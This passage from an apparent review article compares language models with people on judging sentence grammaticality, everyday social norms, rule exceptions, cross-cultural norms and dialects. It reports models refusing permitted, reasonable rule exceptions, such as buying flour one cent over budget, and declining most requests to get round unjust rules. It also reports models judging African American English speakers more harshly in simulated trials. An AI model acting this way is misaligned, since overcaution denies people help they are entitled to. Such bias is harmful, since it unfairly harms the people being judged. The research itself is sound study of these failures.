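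In *Reply to Hu et al*, the original researchers, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from their study, and that comparing pairs is easier than judging one sentence at a time. They found that the probability cutoff that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 58% to 60% correctly, about the same as the models' answers. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a vote for C.

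The complaint about coding is fair, but it does little to explain why GPT-4 did so much better than davinci3. The cutoff is weaker evidence, because unpaired sentences also differ in the message they convey.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Both sets of findings can be true, since a model's probabilities can reflect grammar that it gets wrong when asked. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring how incidental features of a test can hide a model's abilities. For example, davinci2 was close to guessing on the 80 sentences, but *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists* reports that it predicted people's ratings of causative sentences, which describe someone making something happen, with correlations of about 0.9.

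### ChatGPT and the linguists' examples

Dentella and colleagues used only 80 sentences, some of them with unusual constructions. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) used the much larger sample that Sprouse and colleagues had drawn from *Linguistic Inquiry*, with 2,355 sentences illustrating 148 contrasts. They told ChatGPT to act as a linguist and gave it the same three tasks as people. They put each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not affect the response, and asked it 50 times.

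| Task | Correlation with people's answers | Contrasts on which ChatGPT favoured the same side as the linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 0.69 | 139 of 148 |
| Seven-point scale | 0.72 | 141 of 148 |
| Forced choice | 0.39 | 133 of 148 |

Some of these preferences were too small to be statistically significant. On the analysis that Sprouse and colleagues preferred, ChatGPT agreed with the linguists on 89% of the contrasts. Qiu and colleagues reran the same analysis on the human data with newer software and found that ordinary speakers agreed with the linguists on 91%.

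This was the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which Dentella and colleagues tested that same month. It answered 57% of their questions correctly but 88% of Qiu's forced choices. One reason for the gap is that a bias towards answering "yes" cannot affect a choice between two sentences. Such a bias also has little effect on ratings, because adding a point to every rating changes neither the order of the sentences nor the correlation. The choice of sentences probably mattered too, since people also had trouble with some of Dentella's 80 sentences.

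The correlation for forced choice is low because ChatGPT and people sometimes failed on different pairs, even though ChatGPT chose the grammatical sentence almost as often as people did (88% against 89%). More than 90% of people preferred "Who the hell asked who out?" to "Who asked who the hell out?", while ChatGPT chose the second more than 90% of the time. It also preferred "A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach" to "A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach". Qiu and colleagues found no pattern in these failures.

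The tasks seem to measure different kinds of agreement. To get a high correlation on the rating scale, ChatGPT only had to give high ratings to sentences that people find good and low ratings to those they find terrible. In a forced choice, both sentences may be fairly good or both fairly bad, and the answer depends on the small difference between them. A model can therefore agree with people about sentences in general and still miss some of the distinctions that interest linguists.

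In a second study, *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave a slightly later ChatGPT model the sentences that Lau and colleagues had put through machine translation. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.83 when it could only call a sentence natural or unnatural, 0.84 on a four-point scale and 0.81 on a scale from 1 to 100. For Vicuna, a small open model, the correlation was 0.66 with the two-way choice and 0.49 on the four-point scale, where it called nearly every sentence "somewhat natural".

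One person's ratings of such sentences correlate with the average of everyone else's at about 0.7, so ChatGPT, with its 50 answers averaged, came closer to the consensus than a typical speaker. Noise in the human averages limits how well anything can predict them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives the highest possible correlation as the square root of the ratings' reliability. Lau and colleagues' averages correlated at 0.93 or more when new people rated the same sentences, which puts the limit at about 0.96 or higher. ChatGPT's correlation was 0.84, and the gap reflects real disagreement rather than noise in the ratings.

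### Newer models

Dentella, Günther and Leivada repeated their earlier test with GPT-4 and reported the results in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), for the four points of grammar on which earlier models had done worst. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time and people 76%. It accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, so it must have rejected about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones, far more than any earlier model in their tests. It changed its answer slightly more often than people did, 12.5% of the time against 9.6%. The sentences had been online for months by then, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them.

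Agreement with the official labels may also be the wrong goal. Rakshit and colleagues took seven sentences that critics had used to show that models are bad at grammar, and asked 120 people to rate them from 1 to 7. On six of the seven, people's average rating contradicted the label. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the prompt only asked for a judgment, and at 0.89 when it told the model to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 matched the official labels on five of the seven. Seven sentences are too few to give precise correlations, but changing the prompt clearly changed the answers.

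Results for other kinds of sentence are mostly good. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models with people on 64 general statements such as "Tigers have stripes" and reports a correlation of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-72B. Models do worse in languages with less training text. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 correctly judged 83% of English questions with a gap in both halves of a joined phrase, such as "What did Ann buy and Ben sell?", but only 29% of the Norwegian ones.

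Language models don't all lean towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", and cites a 2025 study by Braun in which models leaned towards "no" in English. Inconsistency has become less of a problem, at least for ratings. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), four open models rated sentences containing "if" five times each, and their ratings agreed well from one time to the next.

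### Predicting how Americans rate behaviour

Strimling and colleagues tried the same approach with conduct. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, from a job interview to one's own room, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans (the match is a coincidence) each rated 50 of them on the scale from 0 to 9.

In May 2025 the researchers gave GPT-4.5 the same scenarios. They asked it to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated each scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They also explained in the prompt how to read the short descriptions. For example, "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

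GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.94. On average they missed by 0.68 points. Strimling and colleagues then calculated how far each participant's ratings were from the averages, and none of the 555 came as close. The participants had been able to give only whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded GPT-4.5's estimates. It still beat 553 of them. Three models from later in 2025 did nearly as well:

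| Model | Variance explained | Average error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 89% | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 82% and 91% | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger average error. These figures measure different things, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would explain all of the variance and still have an average error of 1. Claude's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 3.25 and 7.85.

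### What it takes to beat every participant

The participants gave their own ratings, while the models only had to estimate what people would say on the whole. Someone who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the cinema and rates it accordingly has made no mistake, but the comparison counts the difference between that rating and the average as an error.

It is easy to estimate how large these errors should be. Ratings of the same scenario typically have a standard deviation of about 2. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between one person's rating and the average is

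2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6

A predictor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 is only moderately accurate, but its average error of 1.2 is still smaller than the typical participant's.

Beating all 555 is harder, but not by much. Each participant's score is an average over 50 ratings, so chance affects it only a little. If participants were all equally conventional, their scores would have a standard deviation of about

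2 × √(1 − 2/π) ÷ √50 ≈ 0.17

The best of 555 people would then be about three standard deviations below 1.6, at roughly 1.1. All four models were well below that. But a few participants beat the later models, so some people must have unusually conventional views or a better sense of what others think.

A fairer comparison is with a small poll. Averaging the ratings of *k* people reduces the expected error to about 1.6 ÷ √k, which is 0.8 for four people and 0.65 for six. On these assumptions, asking GPT-4.5 is about as good as asking six Americans chosen at random, and asking GPT-5 is about as good as asking four. This is remarkable for a system that has never attended a social event, but it is a more modest result than beating every participant. Adding people to a poll keeps improving it, whereas asking GPT-4.5 again doesn't remove the errors it makes every time.

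Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the tasks and suggest that a future study should ask people to predict the average too. People would probably do better at that, especially if researchers paid them for accuracy, as Krupka and Weber did. The models might still be more accurate than people, but presumably by a smaller margin.

### Reading in church

GPT-4.5's largest errors included three about reading:

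| Reading … | People's average | GPT-4.5's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| in class | 7.89 | 5.29 |
| in church | 6.43 | 2.73 |
| on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 7.64 |

GPT-4.5 gave its highest estimate to the place where people considered reading least appropriate. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people pictured someone reading a hymn or a prayer in church, while the model treated reading as a private activity that ignores the service. They also suggest that GPT-4.5 may have rated mumbling at the movies too low, at 1.27 against people's average of 4.00, because mumbling sounds bad in general but is the politest way to talk during a film. The model rated kissing at the movies too high, at 7.41 against people's average of 4.57, perhaps because romantic scenes in fiction seldom mention the people sitting nearby.

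Several of these errors are what we would expect from a system that had learned how strict each place is but not how the behaviour fits into it. Churches and classrooms restrict most behaviour, while sidewalks restrict very little. Reading is an exception in all three places, because it is part of what people go to church and class for, and people who read while walking on a sidewalk may bump into someone.

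But a wrong estimate does not always mean that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated about 2 for reading in class, 5.74 points below people's average. It more likely interpreted the phrase as reading something unrelated to the lesson than lacked the knowledge that students read in class. Other errors were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, when people's average was 7.72, but none of the later models was wrong by much more than a point.

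Still, the models tended to err in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Random error in the human ratings explains a little of this, because when a scenario's average rating happens to be too high, every model will seem to have underestimated it. But with a typical standard error of 0.32, it should produce correlations of only about 0.1. The rest must come from something the models share, such as similar training text or ways of interpreting a short phrase. Averaging several models' estimates would therefore remove only some of the error.

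### What people do about a breach

Knowing that something is wrong is different from knowing how others will react to it, and models seem to be worse at predicting reactions. For example, "the key to the cabinets are" is ungrammatical, but hardly anyone corrects a stranger who says it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 short descriptions of people breaking everyday norms, such as a man who wears his brother's underwear. They asked 871 people what the person in the story would feel, and what observers would feel, would do and should do. The possible reactions included praise, doing nothing, gossip, confrontation and informing the authorities. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, answered the same questions.

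People's expectations depended heavily on how well the observer knew the person:

| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
|---|---|---|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models expected more punishment and intervention than people did, predicting gossip and verbal confrontation too often and inaction too rarely. Their predictions were least reliable for strangers, although the three large commercial models and one of the smaller ones shifted towards inaction in those cases. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

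GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the acts' inappropriateness and wrongness much as people did, so a stricter view of the acts does not fully explain this harshness. The models also predicted a gentler reaction less often than people did, in which relatives and close friends feel some shame or guilt themselves. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the emotions people chose for these observers, and between 4% and 11% of those the models chose.

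Rai and colleagues suggest that text contains more moral outrage than daily life does, and that further training may reward models for clearly condemning bad behaviour. The first explanation fits writers' preference for events worth telling. But the researchers tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not tell which explanation is right. The human participants also reported what they expected rather than what they had observed, and they may overestimate how often others punish. If so, the models' answers are even further from what happens.

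The models' answers varied less than people's. When people rated how strongly someone would feel an emotion, they used the whole scale fairly evenly, while the models' ratings stayed near the middle. Some of this is expected, because a system that gives its best guess each time will not reproduce the disagreements of several hundred people. But the reduced variation is a serious defect if a researcher wants to use a model in place of survey participants.

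### Labels, averages and whose judgment it is

Earlier benchmarks for norms, such as Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, attached fixed labels to cases and counted how often a model's answers matched them. Averages of people's ratings improve on these labels by showing degrees of approval, and they also reveal when a label is doubtful. Rai and colleagues used only cases that were labeled bad in Social Chemistry 101, but the people they surveyed considered 78% of them socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. A model that always agreed with these people would have lost marks on roughly a quarter of the cases if scored against the labels.

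Close agreement with average ratings can overstate how well a model has learned social norms. A predictor based only on how appropriate each behaviour is in general and how permissive each situation is could get a respectable correlation over the whole grid, without any information about particular combinations, such as reading in church. Testing whether a model has learned these combinations would require comparing the interactions between behaviour and situation in the ratings with those in the estimates. Strimling and colleagues did not report this analysis, though their data are public. It would be worth doing because ChatGPT's judgments of sentences agreed with people's much more closely across the whole range of sentences than within pairs.

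Average ratings also hide disagreement, so a model that predicts them perfectly may still be unable to predict how divided people are. For a contested moral question, a researcher would need to ask the model for the whole distribution of ratings.

Finally, the prompt determines whose judgment a model gives. Rakshit and colleagues got different ratings of the same sentences by asking GPT-4o to answer as different kinds of linguist. This seldom matters with grammar, because different schools of linguistics agree about most sentences. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 for the average judgment of Americans, and its answers did not depend on whether that judgment was a good one. An abolitionist could likewise predict slaveholding neighbours' ratings without sharing their view. GPT-4.5's accuracy is good evidence that text contains much information about what Americans consider appropriate,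 but it doesn't show what standard the model would use if the prompt asked what to do without mentioning Americans.

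## Changes of context and of society

Judging sentences or conduct requires responding to some changes of circumstance and ignoring others. "Because it was raining" is odd on its own but a good answer to "Why did you stay in?" A diabetic who urgently needs sugar has a reason to jump the queue at a deli, while a customer who has just smelled something unpleasant does not. A model could fail either by ignoring the diabetes or by responding to the smell, so researchers need to test for both.

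### Text and pictures before a sentence

*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) measured how a preceding passage affects people's ratings of sentences. As in Lau's 2016 study, the researchers used machine translation to produce sentences of uneven quality. Including the 50 Wikipedia originals, there were 250 sentences. One group rated the sentences alone, from 1 (bad) to 4 (good). A second group first read the three sentences that came before the original in its article, and a third first read three sentences from an unrelated article. Both of these groups had to identify the passage's topic, so they couldn't skip it.

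The passages moved ratings toward the middle of the scale. Sentences that averaged 3.5 or more without a passage lost 0.08 points, and those that averaged 1.5 or less gained 0.45. Chance would produce some of this movement, because a sentence with a very low average probably happened to get slightly harsh raters and will score higher with new ones. Lappin cites a later analysis of the same data that rules out chance as the explanation.

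Distraction is probably part of the cause. A sentence can average 1 or 4 only if every rater gives it that score, so mistakes by distracted raters can only move such an average toward the middle. The unrelated passages had this effect too. But raters consistently scored sentences a little higher after a relevant passage than after an unrelated one, which suggests that a relevant passage also helps readers work out what a garbled sentence means. Nobody had asked the raters whether the sentence fitted the passage, so ideally the passage would have made no difference.

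Pictures hardly affect how acceptable people rate sentences. In *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) took 75 sentences, most of them published in 2025, and used machine translation to make three damaged versions of each. People rated the sentences with no picture, after seeing a picture that matched the original sentence, or after seeing one that belonged to another sentence. The original sentences averaged 3.54, 3.54 and 3.53 in these conditions, and the damaged ones 1.96, 2.02 and 1.94.

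The researchers put the same task to seven models. These are the correlations between the models' ratings and people's:

| Model | No picture | Matching picture | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
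| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

These correlations compare rank orders, so they cannot show whether ratings move toward the middle of the scale. To test this, Jang and colleagues compared three of the better models' ratings of the same sentences with and without pictures. With pictures, GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings moved toward the middle, much as people's do after a passage of text. InternVL3-8B's moved away from the middle, which the researchers could not explain. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard a picture because they process it separately from language, whereas these models combine the picture and the sentence in a single context.

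The smallest model, InternVL3-1B, seems to have collapsed for a different reason. The pictures mostly disrupted its ability to answer the question, since the probabilities it assigned to the sentences correlated with people's ratings almost as well with pictures (0.70) as without them (0.72). *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) reports that pictures also made models' ratings of single abstract words less like people's, and that a matched study with people found no comparable decline.

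### When breaking a rule is acceptable

Passages and pictures should leave a sentence's rating alone, but an emergency should change a judgment about a rule. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, assembled 148 short stories in which somebody might break one of three rules. Two are familiar, and the researchers invented the third, for a summer camp where children may not "cannonball" into the pool. The stories vary the purpose of the rule, who would gain from breaking it and who would lose. The percentages show how many people said that breaking the rule would be acceptable:

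| Rule | A case most people rejected | A case most people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours: 5% | A diabetic urgently needs sugar: 88% |
| No interfering with a neighbour's property | A man breaks all the windows for $100: 3% | He paints over a mural to stop a stranger from killing his son: 87% |
| No cannonballing | A quiet child makes a big splash, and the rule protects artwork from water: 32% | A bee is attacking the child: 70% |

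InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, matched the majority's answer in 64% of cases, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 61%. Of InstructGPT's errors, 98.5% came from applying the rule when people would have allowed an exception. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances.

Jin and colleagues got somewhat better results by asking the model about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before asking for a verdict. Accuracy rose only to 66%, but the model defaulted to "no" less often. Its F1 score, which penalises neglecting either answer, rose from 53.9 to 64.5, compared with 49.4 for random guessing.

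Later models are far more capable but can be just as strict. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 models six situations, each with a rule that could be broken to ten different degrees. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour but doesn't want to pay more than $10. The flour costs $10.01, and 92% of the people would buy it. GPT-4o would not, even when the researchers told it to judge by consequences, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

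People also became stricter as the breach grew. About 60% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only 9% would approve one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused both. Across the study's 60 combinations of situation and degree, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. People treated rule-breaking as a matter of degree, as they do the acceptability of sentences, while the models treated it as almost all or nothing.

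The models may be this strict even if they know when people would make an exception. The researchers asked the models what they themselves would do, not what most people would do, and developers train models to follow instructions such as a price limit. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a related pattern in seven families of models. They declined to help in 75% of cases where a user wanted to get round an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule, even when the model discussed what was wrong with the rule. A model can evidently recognise grounds for an exception without acting on them. To find out how well models understand exceptions, researchers would also have to ask them to predict people's answers to the question about the flour.

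### Reasons that may or may not count

Changing one word in a scenario should sometimes reverse the moral judgment of it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this with something close to minimal pairs. People considered it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The same models had matched people's judgments well on the original scenarios, which may have been in their training text. All four models were fairly old or small, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may well rate the two campaigns differently. The experiment still shows that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's on familiar cases but fail to change when a decisive fact does.

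Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes whose importance is more debatable. In one of their 302 dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers rewrote such dilemmas so that the people in danger were the reader's family, or added vivid details such as terrified screams, or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. They measured the effect as

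shift = P(break the rule | rewritten dilemma) − P(break the rule | original dilemma)

Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted by an average of 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for vivid details and 8.3 for stated benefits. The models' shifts were similar in size, but on average the models responded most to stated benefits and least to family, the reverse of people's order.

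People and models also shifted their judgments on different dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the kind of change. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few dilemmas, but they suggest that a model can agree with people about a case and disagree about what would change the judgment.

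It isn't obvious that a model should copy the shifts in human judgments. Many moral philosophers would deny that a hostage's life matters more because the hostage is one's cousin, and the screams add little to what a reader already knows about hostages. A linguist can say in advance that a passage about another topic has no bearing on subject-verb agreement, but a researcher studying moral judgments needs a moral view, either their own or the average person's, to decide which circumstances of an act are relevant.

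### Picnics and bad smells

Some circumstances are irrelevant on almost any view. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or of a foul smell. They placed each text before a moral choice and joined the two with the word "Later". Some choices were dilemmas and others were clear-cut, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers then calculated how strongly the model favoured the action that followed a moral rule:

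P(follow the rule) ÷ [P(follow the rule) + P(break the rule)]

Unpleasant texts lowered this figure for most models. It fell the most for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, by more than 30 percentage points on average in the clear-cut cases. Most of that drop apparently came from having any extra text in the prompt, since pleasant and neutral texts also lowered the model's figure. No model's figure was much more than 10 points lower after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones.

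Images had much weaker effects, at most about 1 or 2 points. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier in several of the tests. The unpleasant texts made no statistically significant difference to its judgments of other people's everyday behaviour.

Shaw and colleagues did not give the same task to people. They cite older experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, but those experiments measured helping, not moral judgment. Landy and Goodwin (2015) provide a closer comparison in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, where they pooled experiments on disgust unrelated to what was being judged. Disgust made people's judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and the effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for unpublished results. GPT-4.1's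 steadiness would therefore be within the human range, but a drop of 30 points would be far outside it.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and for two of them it made the effect larger. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect without removing it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence the user's decision. Such reasoning is sensible for predicting the next event in a story but poor for deciding what is right.

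### Ninety societies

A change of society matters for many everyday norms, and models handle it badly. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against their survey of 90 societies, the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked the models to estimate each society's average rating of each of the survey's 150 scenarios, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each model answered every question five times.

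The researchers separated the size of the differences between societies from their pattern. For size, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages, so a result of 1 means that the model spread the societies out as much as the survey did. For pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, which shows whether the model knew which societies are more accepting. They did this for every scenario and averaged the results. An invented example with three societies shows that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

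| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model X | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model Y | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model X ranks the societies perfectly but makes them look too similar. Model Y gets the amount of variation right but confuses A with B. The four real models did badly on both measures:

| Model | Size | Pattern | Average error within a society |
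|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Noise in the ratings explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, the researchers put the correlations between 0.26 and 0.40.

The low correlations are the more serious result. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should guess close to the worldwide average for all of them, so some underestimation is sensible. If *s* is the size measure and *r* the correlation, and if the model gets the worldwide average right, then its average squared error, relative to that of a guess that ignores society altogether, is

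1 + s² − 2rs

For GPT-5 this comes to 1 + 0.24 − 0.26, or about 0.98, so its estimates of how the 90 societies differ were only about 2% better than treating them all as identical. The figure is about 0.91 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. These calculations are rough because they use averages over 150 scenarios, but they also show that stretching the estimates to the right size would make them worse. The formula gives the smallest error when *s* equals *r*, and all four models already spread the societies out more than that.

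The models distinguished societies much better on behaviour that people consider vulgar. They did fairly well on kissing and flirting, and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, the models' accuracy in distinguishing societies correlated at 0.88 with how often people chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense" as the main objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ on vulgar behaviour. A guidebook will warn tourists about kissing in public but is unlikely to mention reading a newspaper. The researchers call this explanation provisional because they compared only 15 behaviours.

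Repeating 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimated differences also grew but remained too small. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were especially easy to compare because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic. Prompt language also matters for moral dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, notes that models' judgments align well with some languages and poorly with others.

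Eriksson and colleagues cautiously suggest that the models may lack information about particular societies, that the prompts may fail to draw it out, or that the models may convert that information poorly into numbers. The models do not compress numbers in general, since within each society their ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did. If poor conversion only shrank the differences, it could not by itself explain the low correlations, because shrinking leaves a correlation unchanged.

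The survey is limited because about 70% of respondents were students and none of the samples was nationally representative. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its answers still had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' ratings. The samples also matched nationally representative surveys fairly well on values such as belief in God. Errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of this apparent bias toward rich countries disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

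### Dialects and smaller languages

Grammar also varies between groups, and the usual tests treat one variety as correct. "The cats annoys Tim", given earlier as an example of an error, is well formed in some dialects of northern England and Scotland, where a verb can end in -s after a plural noun. In African American English, "She be working" means that she usually works. The construction has its own rules, so "She be working right now" is a mistake in that dialect too.

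Minimal pairs are a poor test of whether a model knows such a dialect. In the earlier calculation, the standard sentence about the cats was 1,000 times as probable as any particular slip. Suppose that one writer in 1,000 uses the northern rule. The dialect sentence is then about twice as probable as it would be from slips alone, but the standard sentence is still about 500 times as probable as the dialect sentence. A model that had learned both varieties perfectly would assign the higher probability to the standard form every time. A fairer test would present a passage written in the dialect, then compare a sentence that follows the dialect's rules with one that breaks them. The passage would indicate which grammar applies, much as naming a country should indicate which norms apply.

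Researchers have used dialect more directly to study how models judge speakers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same message in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the speaker. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 69% of these speakers and 62% of standard American English speakers. The more recent models described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them openly.

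Because each pair carries the same message, the difference must come from the dialect. Dialect is irrelevant to a trial verdict, but it consistently shifted the models' responses in line with an old human prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models assigned lower perplexity to African American English, which suggests a better grasp of it, yet showed stronger covert prejudice against its speakers.

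Smaller languages have a simpler problem, a shortage of text, which probably explains GPT-4's weak results in Norwegian. More Norwegian text should help with grammar, because every sentence is an example of the language.

### Whether the majority dominates in the same way

Models default to a majority variety in both grammar and social norms. A model prefers standard English verbs unless something in the prompt points to a dialect. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. However, these default ratings matched Americans' survey answers less closely than they matched the answers from between 3 and 23 other societies, depending on the model.

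A prompt can override a model's default grammar more easily than its default social norms. A prompt in Norwegian makes clear which grammar applies, even if the model has learned that grammar imperfectly. But a prompt in Arabic could come from any of some twenty countries, and even a model trained on a lot of Arabic text may be unable to identify which society's manners a given page describes. People who are not Algerian may also have written much of its training text about Algerian manners. More text from a society will therefore improve a model's grammar more reliably than its handling of local norms, unless the text describes ordinary behaviour and makes clear where it takes place.

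## What is found inside the models

A model's probabilities and its answers can disagree about the same item, as Mistral-7B's did on the stories about right and wrong. Researchers who can download a model can also examine the calculations behind both. In many of the models they have examined, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences produce different patterns of internal activity, and these patterns are largely independent of how probable the sentences are. Judgments about morals, manners and prudence rely on much of the same computation, and some models rate a sentence as less grammatical when it describes an immoral act.

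### How researchers look inside

A model represents each token in its input as a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, uses 2,048 numbers per token and has 16 layers.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a sentence from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes the sentence. Researchers record the activations for many labelled sentences, train the probe on some and test it on others.

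A direction is a pattern of change in the activations that goes with a property. The easiest way to find one is to average the activations for each of two kinds of sentence and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model used only two numbers per sentence, which averaged (5, 2) for grammatical sentences and (1, 2) for ungrammatical ones. The difference is (4, 0), so grammaticality shows up only in the first number. A new sentence at (4, 7) is on the grammatical side, because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1.

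In ablation, researchers remove a direction or a component to see what changes. Ablating the direction in the example would turn (4, 7) into (0, 7), and the model would have to compute its output without that information. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations.

Activation patching copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another. A researcher might give a model the phrase "mocking a crying child" but replace one component's output with its output for "comforting a crying child". If the model's verdict becomes more favourable, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two phrases.

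A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Ablation, steering and patching give better evidence of use because they change the model's behaviour.

### Probes trained on damaged sentences

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for grammaticality without any judgments from linguists. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books and damaged a copy of each by adding up to five random words, removing up to five words, or reordering five neighbouring words. Adding a word, for example, turned "They had to do it" into "They had to Krenz do it". The probe learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the last token.

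People seldom make errors like these, so the interesting question was whether the probe would also recognise ordinary ones, such as "The cats licked itself". Wang and colleagues tested it on BLiMP and on two other English collections, CoLA and SyntaxGym, in six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. These are the approximate results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | String probability, corrected for length | Probe |
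|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs | 75% | 88% |
| BLiMP, all sentences mixed | 58% | 79% |
| CoLA, mixed | 64% | 80% |
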